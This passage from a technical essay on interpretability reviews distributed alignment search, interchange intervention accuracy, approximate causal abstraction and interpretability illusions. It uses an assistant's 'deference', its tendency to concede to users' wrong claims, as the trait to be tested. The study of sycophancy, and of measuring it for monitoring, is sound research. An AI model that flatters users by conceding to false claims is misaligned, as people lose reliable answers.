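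Tigges and colleagues also suspected that their direction might be an average of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores this possibility by separating a shared sentiment direction from a part that varies with how a text uses sentiment, and intervening on both. Deference could likewise have one direction common to all disputes and others specific to facts, plans or feedback.

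### Following the context or prior knowledge

The learned swap that most resembles the deference design concerns what a model does when its prompt contradicts what it knows. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and then asked for the capital. An instruction told the model either to use the statement or to ignore it. If w is this instruction, the expected answer is

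Y = the answer in the context if w = use; the answer from prior knowledge if w = ignore

The instruction plays the role of D, and the false statement resembles a user's wrong claim. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the task so that it would follow both instructions reliably. Swapping the attention outputs at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from one answer to the other. The answer from the context became likely only after layer 24. The network therefore seems to register which source to use well before it retrieves the answer. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the network registers a user's opinion early.

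Next, they used what was essentially one-dimensional DAS to learn a direction at layer 16 from pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction.

These training swaps cannot distinguish a direction that carries the instruction to ignore the context from one that carries the answer itself, such as "Paris". Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same false statement, so the counterfactual prediction is always the source's own answer, which either direction would produce. The deference design avoids this problem by using different questions in the base and source inputs.

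Minder and colleagues closed much of the gap in another way. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along the direction, u, to a constant:

h_new = (I − u uᵀ) h + c u

with c = 6 for using the context and c = −6 for ignoring it. Because the constant is the same for every question, it contains no information about Paris or London. The model got both answers to a question right, one for each setting, in 83% of cases. With written instructions and no intervention, the figure was 95%.

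This result comes from fixed values rather than swaps, so it is not an IIA. The researchers chose 6 and −6 because these values worked well on a validation set, which gave them some of the freedom they would have in steering to tune the intervention. Unlike steering, the intervention replaces the network's own value instead of adding to it, so every prompt ends up at 6 or −6.

The direction also worked in models without the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create it. With the intervention, the original instruct model reached 73% without any examples of the task, well above its score with written instructions. The base model scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it also did better with the intervention than with instructions alone. Versions of the model that performed the task better also separated the two instructions more clearly along the direction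 (correlation 0.908). The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

This experiment lacks several things that a test of deference would need. The statement in the prompt always contradicts the model's knowledge, so no case corresponds to a user who is right, where both settings should give the same answer. The instruction applies to a single question and doesn't describe a character. The experiment also covers only one kind of behaviour, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction affects others, such as following instructions in general.

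The direction is still an alternative explanation for effects attributed to a deference variable. The general updating hypothesis is that an assistant concedes to users because it gives weight to whatever its prompt asserts, and this direction seems to control something very similar. A researcher who had learned a subspace for deference could apply the context direction to the same disputes about Sydney. If the context direction made a firm assistant concede as often as the deference subspace did, and the deference subspace also made the assistant accept a textbook's false claims, the supposed trait would probably be a general tendency to follow the context.

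## What does a score between chance and perfect mean?

Suppose a researcher runs the deference test, and the network's answer matches the counterfactual prediction after 80% of the swaps. Strict causal abstraction requires agreement after every swap, so the deference model is not an exact description of this network. It could still be a good approximation, depending on what the researcher counted as agreement, which swaps they ran and how they summarised the results.

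### Approximate abstraction

Geiger and colleagues build these three choices into their definition of approximate abstraction. A function Sim compares the network's translated state after an intervention with the state that the high-level model predicts. A probability distribution P determines how often each intervention occurs. A statistic S, such as the mean, turns all the comparisons into one number:

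S_{i∼P} [ Sim( τ(N_{I←i}(x)), H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x)) ) ]

IIA is the case where Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, P is the rule for drawing base and source inputs, and S is the mean.

The same model can look very different under other measures of error. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a high-level model of addition works only with multiples of ten. It treats 17 + 25 as 10 + 20 and predicts 30, although the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. Its prediction is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, as Geiger and colleagues report, but the largest error is 10, and the prediction matches the rounded sum exactly in 55% of cases.

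The basic definition in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest error. A high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α if its prediction is at most α away from the translated low-level result in every context and under every allowed intervention. When α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

Beckers and colleagues also explain why this can be too strict. Someone could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people don't mean that when they set a thermostat. An abstract model is often meant to leave out such rare cases. They therefore offer versions that average over contexts, count only errors above a chosen size, or weight each low-level way of carrying out an intervention by its probability.

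With yes-or-no agreement, the lowest score on any single swap is nearly useless for a language model, because one failure among thousands of swaps gives the same result as failure on all of them. A compromise is to average over questions within each of the 16 kinds of pair in the deference design and report the lowest average. This distinguishes a network that scores about 80% on every kind of pair from one that scores 100% on 13 kinds and 0% on the other three, although both score about 80% overall.

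An explanation can score well on either kind of average and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that interpretable replacement networks, which researchers analyse in place of the original model, are highly sensitive to such inputs in several model families. These failures would matter more if a developer used a deference variable to monitor an assistant than if a researcher used it only for scientific description.

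### Swaps that score 75% without transferring deference

A swap can succeed on 12 of the 16 pairs without transferring any deference. A swap with no effect gets this score because the answer should stay the same in 12 pairs. A swap also gets it if it copies the source's answer, as whole-state patching in a late layer might, or if it makes the assistant concede every time.

The table also includes a swap that transfers the status of the user's claim instead of the level of deference. The last column shows the score if the researcher draws the four pairs that should change half of the time:

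| Effect of the swap | Answer should change (4 pairs) | User wrong, same deference (4 pairs) | User right (8 pairs) | All 16 pairs | Half should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Copies the source's answer | 3 | 3 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| Always concedes | 2 | 2 | 8 | 75% | 67% |
| Transfers the claim's status | 1 | 3 | 6 | 63% | 50% |

On the 16 pairs, a score of 80% is only a fifth of the way from 75% to 100%. Sampling more of the pairs where the answer should change lowers the score of a swap that does nothing. But copying the source's answer still scores 75%, because it succeeds on three quarters of the pairs whether or not the answer should change.

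Results for each kind of pair are more informative. Copying the source's answer scores 0 on four of the 16 kinds, including the one where a deferential assistant facing a wrong claim receives the state of a firm assistant facing a right one. Every swap in the table scores 0 on at least one kind, whereas a subspace that carries deference but transfers it somewhat noisily might score around 80% on all 16. The researcher should therefore publish all 16 averages next to the scores of these trivial swaps.

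The score also depends on how many units each swap replaces. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. It agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being replaced in a swap, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%.

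Such choices can change which of two explanations looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines circuits, subsets of a network's parts thought to produce a behaviour. The researchers edited known circuits to make candidates of equal size, then checked whether the candidate with the better average score also behaved better on held-out inputs. On one task, the better-scoring candidate behaved worse in 4.5% of comparisons when the interventions used activations from other prompts, and in 18.2% when they set activations to zero.

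### Three explanations of the same 80%

Even if 80% is well above every trivial score, it has at least three possible explanations.

The deference model might be exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others that the researcher can describe. For example, it might hold when an instruction sets the assistant's character but fail when earlier turns of the conversation set it. IIA counts pairs of inputs, so a score of 80% is not the share of good inputs, meaning those for which the model holds. If swaps succeed only when both inputs are good, and always do then, a score of 80% implies that about 89% of inputs are good (0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8). If the other swaps succeed half of the time by luck, the share is about 77%.

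The causal model might instead be only approximately right on every prompt. The swap could transfer most of the difference in deference while other parts of the state still partly reflect the original level. Whether the answer changes would then depend on how close the assistant already was to conceding, and failures would occur across all kinds of prompts.

The network might also implement a different causal model that makes the same predictions for most pairs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens, each true half of the time. They then tested a deliberately incomplete high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found a site where swapping this variable gave an IIA of about 78%, which is roughly the score that simple arithmetic predicts.

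A later search found C at the same site. If the site holds only C, a swap always gives the predicted answer when C is true in the source, because the answer is then true whatever A and B are. When C is false in the source, the swap gives the predicted answer only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability 5/8. The expected IIA is 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 81%. A hypothesis about the wrong variable can therefore score around 80% even if the network and the swap are noiseless.

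### Finding the inputs for which a model holds

To tell such cases apart, Li and colleagues draw a graph with one point for each input that the network answers correctly. They connect two points if the swaps between those inputs match the high-level model in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they test whether the division reflects something general about the inputs by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

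In the logic task, one group consisted mainly of inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was the value of C. In the remaining inputs, "A and B" was mostly true. Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable. DAS found a nearly perfect site for it, and another round of the procedure separated A from B. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

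If failures were scattered at random, with an 80% chance of success in each direction, about 64% of the pairs would be connected, but the search would find only small groups, and a classifier could learn nothing from the inputs.

Li and colleagues also studied how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds information in a list. The prompt contained ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", and the question was who had filled the cup. The high-level model had one variable, the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of the pairs in the graph had a connection. The good inputs were mostly those in which the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last. Selecting new inputs by this rule gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them with a classifier that used features from the network's activations gave 98%. So the positional model describes the network poorly on the whole task but very well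 on a part of it that can be defined in advance.

A high score within a group can also be trivial. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tried to isolate a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that represents a city's language. The subspace they learned had an IIA of 14.3% on held-out data, but about 98% within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so a swap that does nothing would also succeed. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. In a test of deference, a high score within a group of only firm assistants would be trivial for the same reason. A high score supports the trait model only if the group contains both levels of deference and both kinds of claim.

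### Different models for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis is mostly right when 70% of swaps succeed, or whether the high-level model could still be completely misleading. They propose using different causal models for different inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and by layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, causal models in which the network had added two of the numbers had intermediate scores. They interpret this as a gradual transition, in which the network has reached different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

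A combined model divides the inputs among several such hypotheses. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial model, which specifies the final answer but none of the steps before it. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial model. They then measure how strong a combined model can be for a given minimum IIA. For each hypothesis, their algorithm starts with the inputs that take part in the greatest number of successful swaps and adds more until the group's IIA would fall below that minimum.

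Their other task was to evaluate logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required an IIA of 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, every hypothesis and combination covered all the inputs. An IIA of 80% was therefore not enough to distinguish between hypotheses about quite different intermediate steps.

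The added flexibility may inflate the scores. The algorithm chooses the groups using the same swaps that determine their scores, so some inputs may join a group only because their swaps happened to succeed. There are only 64 possible inputs, so there are no new ones to check this on. In a test of deference, the researcher can write more prompts, and so could state a rule for dividing them and then apply it to new ones.

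How a combined model divides the inputs determines what it implies about a trait. If a single deference variable works for all behaviours, but only when the opening is an explicit instruction, the network has a trait variable with a narrow set of causes. If one variable works for factual disputes and a different one is needed for feedback on weak work, the combined model treats these as separate dispositions, and its high score counts against a general trait.

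### Scores for a trait with degrees

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores each swap as a success or a failure, so it misses most of what matters about a trait that varies by degree. If a firm assistant's log odds of conceding to a wrong claim start at −2, IIA counts a swap that raises them to −0.1 as a failure and one that raises them to 0.1 as a success. It also doesn't penalize a swap that raises them too far.

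A better measure compares the shift that the high-level model predicts with the shift that occurs. For each pair, let p be the predicted change in log odds and o the observed change. One possible score is

G = 1 − Σ(o − p)² / Σp²

G is 1 if every shift matches its prediction and 0 if the swap does nothing. It is negative if the observed shifts are further from the predictions than no shift at all would be. The sums in G can include pairs with a predicted shift of zero, for which the ratio of observed to predicted shift would be undefined.

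Here are two invented swaps into the firm assistant, from three sources with different levels of deference. Swap A transfers 60% of each difference, and swap B pushes the assistant to the same extreme every time:

| Source | Predicted log odds | After swap A | After swap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly deferential | 1 | −0.2 | 6 |
| Clearly deferential | 2 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Very deferential | 3 | 1.0 | 6 |
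| **Yes-or-no agreement** | | **67%** | **100%** |
| **G** | | **0.84** | **0** |

Swap B has a perfect IIA score, but it acts like a switch and loses the differences among the sources. Swap A preserves their order and spacing, so it should count as better evidence for a trait that comes in degrees.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists effect-size error and recovery of counterfactual effects among its measures of whether an explanation identifies the right causes. Like Chen and colleagues, Asiaee measures the share of the full difference that a swap transfers, but he replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. He argues that this clipping is often acceptable because extreme values can come from unnatural internal states. For deference, clipping would hide the problem with swap B by giving it a perfect score of 1, while swap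 A would get 0.6.

The score also depends on the scale. If the researcher compares probabilities of conceding instead of log odds, swap A is off by 26 percentage points on average and swap B by only 14, because log odds of 3 and 6 both mean near certainty. Asiaee found a similar effect in the digit network. When swaps replaced about half of the units, agreement was 67.4% if he counted matching answers and 57.8% if he compared output probabilities. The researcher therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the results. Log odds are the natural choice if deference adds to the tendency to concede in the high-level model.

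### How precise is the score?

Any score from a sample of swaps also has a sampling error, which papers often leave out. For n independent swaps and a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a simple interval that contains the true average with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

observed average ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), an IIA of 80% from 200 swaps has an interval of about 70% to 90%, which includes the 75% from the trivial swaps. With 1,000 swaps, the interval is 75.7% to 84.3%. Exact intervals for yes-or-no results are somewhat narrower.

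This interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good will overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size at once. The simplest kind is wide, at about 19 percentage points on either side of the score after 200 swaps.

A tighter kind uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the true average, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before each result, that it will be above m or that it will be below m. If m is the true average, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the researcher can rule out every m for which the capital reaches 20. In the digit network with the smaller swaps, this method needed 64 trials to establish that one simplification's agreement was at least 90%, while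 the simpler method needed 1,141. The reduction in trials is largest when nearly all results are the same, so it would be smaller for a score near 80%.

The researcher may also want to test some kinds of pair more often, such as those that failed before, and can correct for this with weights. In the deference design, a quarter of the pairs should change the answer. If the researcher draws these pairs half of the time, each success among them should count as 0.5 and each success among the others as 1.5. The weighted average then estimates the score that counts all 16 pairs equally. If the researcher compares 32 layers and reports the best, a simple correction is to divide δ by 32.

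These guarantees hold only if each swap is drawn independently. A hundred prompts make 10,000 ordered pairs, but a single unusual prompt affects 199 of them, so an interval that treats all the pairs as independent would be far too narrow if it is meant to apply to new prompts. Asiaee points out that a valid interval applies only to the chosen score under the chosen distribution. It does not establish that the high-level model has the right causal structure.

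### Neither a probability nor an amount

IIA is the probability that a randomly drawn swap succeeds, so an IIA of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that the network has the trait. That chance also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and on how well rival hypotheses predict the same results.

Suppose a noisy deference variable would make 80% of swaps succeed, and copying the source's answer would make 75% succeed. If 80 out of 100 swaps succeed, that result is only about twice as likely under the deference hypothesis as under the copying hypothesis. If the two hypotheses were equally plausible before the test, deference now has a probability of about 67%. If copying would also make 80% of swaps succeed, the result would not change the probabilities.

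The results for each kind of pair can be far more decisive than the overall score. For example, when a deferential assistant facing a wrong claim receives the state of a firm assistant facing a right one, a swap that only copies the source's answer should never succeed. If eight out of ten such swaps succeed, simple copying is no longer a serious explanation, even though the overall score is still 80%.

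The score also doesn't measure how deferential an assistant is. Suppose two networks each have a deference variable that transfers perfectly. In the first, the log odds of conceding to a wrong claim are −2 after a firm opening and 2 after a deferential one. In the second, they are −0.5 and 0.5. Both networks have an IIA of 100% if the researcher scores the more likely answer, but the probability of conceding rises from 12% to 88% in the first and only from 38% to 62% in the second.

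## When does a high score not show that the network uses the variable?

DAS searches only for a subspace in which swaps produce the predicted answers. It may find the subspace that stores the network's level of deference, but any other subspace in which swaps produce the same answers meets this criterion equally well. A network could therefore score 95% on all 16 kinds of pair in the deference design without having a deference variable.

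### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is

0 × h_1 + 2 × h_2 + 1 × h_3 = x

The third neuron carries the number to the output. The first neuron also contains the number but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second neuron dormant, because it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it changed.

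With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, different swaps give these results:

| What the swap copies | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two neurons, and swapping either one alone doesn't change the output. The base and source states differ along this direction only because the first neuron differs. Swapping along it splits that difference between the two neurons, adding 2 to each, and the extra 2 in the dormant second neuron raises the output by 4. The output matches the prediction exactly, although the network never passes the number to the output this way.

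Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once. It stores a record of whether the repeated name came first or second, and later attention heads use that record to pick the other name. Replacing the record with one from a sentence that has the names in the opposite order should make the model pick the repeated name instead.

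They used DAS to learn one direction at each of two sites. One was the MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. The other site was the residual stream just after that layer. The scores show how far each swap lowered the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning that no preference remained on average:

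| What the swap copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the learned direction needs its disconnected part to have much effect, and copying the whole state slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, the learned direction works almost as well without that part. (There, "disconnected" means having no influence on the three attention heads that mainly use the record, since no part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component.)

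Makelov and colleagues already evaluated the MLP direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, so testing on new data would not have exposed it. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP takes part in that communication.

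Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a poor test because it would reject even the third neuron of the toy network. They calculate that the removal reduces that neuron's direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and that a swap along what remains has only 20% of the original effect.

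This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder is rescaled to length one, as in the original test, the swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because it leaves the same remainder. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good direction does. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network, whose output depends on the hidden state along a single direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP can affect the residual stream along 768 directions.

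Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They often got scores of about 85% in their own work on a larger model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components usually share a signal, and three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. The two groups also disagree about well-supported cases, which Wu and colleagues would treat as discoveries about latent structure in the network and Makelov and colleagues consider illusions.

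This disagreement matters less for a trait than it seems. The test is meant to establish whether a component helps produce the assistant's own deference, and a latent pathway might show only how someone could make the assistant deferential. If copying the component's whole state from a deferential run leaves a firm assistant just as firm, then finding a direction inside it that makes the assistant deferential when patched is poor evidence that the component normally produces deference.

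In the main deference test, the base and source inputs contain different questions, so whole-state patching also transfers the question and the status of the user's claim. The comparison therefore needs additional prompt pairs that differ only in the opening, so that whole-state patching transfers only what the opening changed at the site. The researcher should run both whole-state patching and the learned swap on these pairs. If the site is an MLP, the researcher should also repeat the learned swap without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where all information from earlier layers at the same position passes through the site.

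### Alignment maps that can fit any network

DAS can only rotate the activations before it swaps a block of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and some variables may lie along curves that no rotation can isolate. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm.

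The two assumptions are input-injectivity, which roughly means that different inputs put the network in different states, and output-surjectivity, which roughly means that every possible output follows from some state. Language models come close to satisfying input-injectivity.

The theorem is plausible because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. A network might have no deference variable but keep a distinct state for every prompt. The map gives each state two labels, one for the level of deference in the prompt and one for everything else, including the exact wording. A swap combines the source's deference label with the base's other label. No real prompt has this combination, so the map can translate it into any unused state, including one from which the network gives the predicted answer. The swap then succeeds almost entirely because of how the researcher's map translates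 the labels.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with non-linear maps. They reached 100% IIA on the task with Mary and John in untrained language models with random weights. They also found near-perfect maps for the smallest models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task. Finally, they repeated the founding DAS experiment on pairs of shapes. The original study had found the first layer easier to match to the algorithm than later ones, and had taken this as a sign of where the network compares the shapes. In the repeat, the first layer was no longer easier to match.

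The theorem does not apply if researchers allow only rotations as maps, but that restriction assumes that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces. More complex maps may reveal variables that a rotation would miss, but researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as training progressed. A trait test could make a similar comparison by reporting the simplest map that works in the trained assistant and the simplest that works in an untrained copy.

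Linear maps can also produce misleadingly high scores. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) highlights a finding that Wu and colleagues published in 2023, before the dispute over dormant pathways. They found that DAS had a substantial effect even in randomly initialised models, and even when its training labels were irrelevant words. In a network with random weights, the state still depends on the input and changing the state still changes the output, so a search can combine a direction that varies with the input and one that changes the output. The toy network's misleading direction is a combination of this kind.

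Arora and colleagues responded in CausalGym (2024), a benchmark of methods for locating grammatical variables, by including control tasks with arbitrary labels. A method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control. DAS had the highest scores, but Rozner and Shain note that it was on average less selective than methods that do not train on the model's output, including difference in means.

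For deference, one control would repeat the full search with "high" and "low" assigned to the openings at random. Another would repeat it in a copy of the network with random weights. Each search should use the same number of dimensions, training pairs and candidate layers, because a control with fewer chances to succeed would make the real result look better than it is. If the real search scores 90% and the search with shuffled labels scores 70% on its own held-out pairs, most of the real score reflects what DAS can do with almost any labels.

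Testing the map on unfamiliar openings and new behaviours also helps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a network and an algorithm, but not that a map learned from factual disputes will work on poor plans. There is no reason to expect a lookup table for one set of prompts to work on another. Success on a new behaviour is therefore better evidence than a higher score on the old one, although a dormant pathway could also generalise if the behaviours end in similar answers.

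Rozner and Shain fine-tune a model on a single example and measure which other examples change with it, which requires no alignment map. For instance, they change one use of "taller" and see whether the change spreads more to other comparatives than to nouns such as "teacher". On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the separation between the two classes was 0.74 to 0.89 in five trained models and 0.51 to 0.54 in the same models before training.

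A similar check would fine-tune an assistant on one reply in which it gives in about Australia's capital, then test whether it also gives in more often about poor plans. This would show whether the behaviours share something that training changes, which is a broader claim than saying one value in the activations controls them. But it could provide evidence for a deference variable without depending on the choice of map.

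### Learned parts that do more than the whole state

A single direction is the least flexible subspace that DAS can learn, yet copying it often changes a model's answer more than copying the whole state does. Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction, at 109.8%, is one example. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows when this happens and argues that most of the excess comes from how DAS learns the direction.

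Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each activation. To first order, meaning that the later layers respond in proportion to the change, the effects are

whole state: w · Δ

one direction d of length one: (w · d)(d · Δ)

If d_1, …, d_n are perpendicular directions that together span the whole space, then

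(w · d_1)(d_1 · Δ) + … + (w · d_n)(d_n · Δ) = w · Δ

The effects of the individual directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

The three-neuron network illustrates this, and the formulas are exact for it because it is linear. Its w is (0, 2, 1), and changing the input from 1 to 5 gives a Δ of (4, 0, 4), so swapping the whole state raises the output by 4. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ, at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Swapping along it puts the network in the state (3.0, 2.5, 4.3) and raises the output from 1 to 9.3. This effect of 8.3 is more than twice that of swapping the whole state.

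The excess comes from the second neuron, which the swap raises from 0 to 2.5, while the real change from 1 to 5 leaves it at 0. The rest of the real change must therefore lower the neuron by 2.5, which gives the remaining directions an effect of −4.3. These directions only undo the increase that the learned direction introduced, so they contain no opposing mechanism.

If an assistant's source run had log odds of conceding of 5, and the output were those log odds, 9.3 would be a worse match than 5. But DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises toward 1, so 9.3 would give a lower loss than 5. IIA would count either value as a success.

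Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, the final state from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Copying the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS with squared error to match the effect of replacing the input on each pair, starting from the same directions, the median result was within 3% of that effect.

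The theory also predicts how large the excess can become. If all pairs share one readout direction, and θ is the angle between it and the average change in the state, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole state, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The median angle in tasks with two possible answers was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about 3.3. The formula's typical error was between 2% and 6% for each model. This accuracy is strong evidence for the explanation, because researchers can calculate the angle before training any direction.

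Inside the network, researchers have to measure the effect of copying the whole state at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. In one film review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the full effect of the input, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%. Most of the difference disappeared when they held the later attention weights at their base-run values. Copying the learned direction had apparently made the last position attend more to the verb, which copying the whole state did not do.

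At 4,300 of these sites, patching the learned direction changed the answer, but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching one other region of the sentence. The direction's effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the input's effect. But a researcher who relied on DAS alone might include such sites in a map of where the network stores a variable.

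IIA doesn't always show the excess: DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching at only 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess. When both methods get every pair right, their IIA is the same even if one pushes the answer much further. Testing on new examples doesn't solve this problem, because a direction that overshoots on the training pairs usually overshoots on similar new pairs too.

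Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check. First, the researcher measures the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with another region, and uses the larger effect as the reference. Second, the researcher reports the learned effect as a multiple of this reference and attributes anything above 1 to the training objective. Third, if the reference is not clearly above zero, the researcher should not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. Repeating the swap with attention frozen then shows how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

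Suppose a firm assistant has log odds of −2 for conceding to a wrong claim, and a deferential one has log odds of 2 on a prompt that differs only in its opening. At some site, patching the whole state raises the firm assistant's log odds to −1, while patching only the learned subspace raises them to 1. The whole state therefore transfers a quarter of the difference and the subspace three quarters. The site may well carry some of the assistant's deference, but patching the whole state does not produce two thirds of the subspace's effect.

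The researcher can also train the subspace to match the effect of patching the whole state at the site, using squared error as the loss. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's maps, this brought the learned effects close to those of the whole state. Training it to match the full effect of the input did not, because most single sites carry only part of that effect.

A simpler comparison uses the difference between the mean states after deferential and firm openings. Across the sites where comparison was possible, an interchange along such a direction had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching. The average gradient had 0.93 times that effect, but the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times. A difference between means therefore seems a reasonable safeguard against inflated effects, though it may be worse at separating deference from other things the openings change.

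The toy network's misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would pass this check, because its effect is 4, the same as that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the variable's. They tested only base models and, inside the network, only single directions, whereas a deference test would use an assistant that has had further training and perhaps a larger subspace. A reference that covers at most two regions could also be too low, because deference may be spread over many token positions.

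### States that the network never produces

Both the dormant pathway and the inflated effect involve states that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues found such states with several common methods, as described earlier, and they also ask when the states matter. They call a departure from natural states harmless if it does not change the computation that the researcher's claim is about. If ψ stands for that computation and X for the relevant states, a departure v is harmless when

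ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

In the three-neuron network, changing the first neuron from 1 to 5 gives the unnatural state (5, 0, 1), but the output is still 1. A departure from natural states is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, or if it changes behaviour that the test does not measure. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. The misleading swap in the toy network supports the claim that a swap along this direction can replace the output, but not the claim that the network normally carries the number along this direction.

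A misleading swap can leave the network closer to its natural states than a correct swap does, so measuring that distance is not enough to detect the problem. In the toy network, the natural states all have the form (t, 0, t). The correct swap of the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away from the nearest natural state. The misleading swap gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.4 away. Tanyel and Ayvaz also point out that a learned swap never moves the state further than the real change between the two inputs does, so it can activate a hidden pathway without moving the state unusually far.

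Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that penalizes swapped states for departing from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In small synthetic tasks, a version of the term that applies only to the subspace also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present the method as only an initial step.

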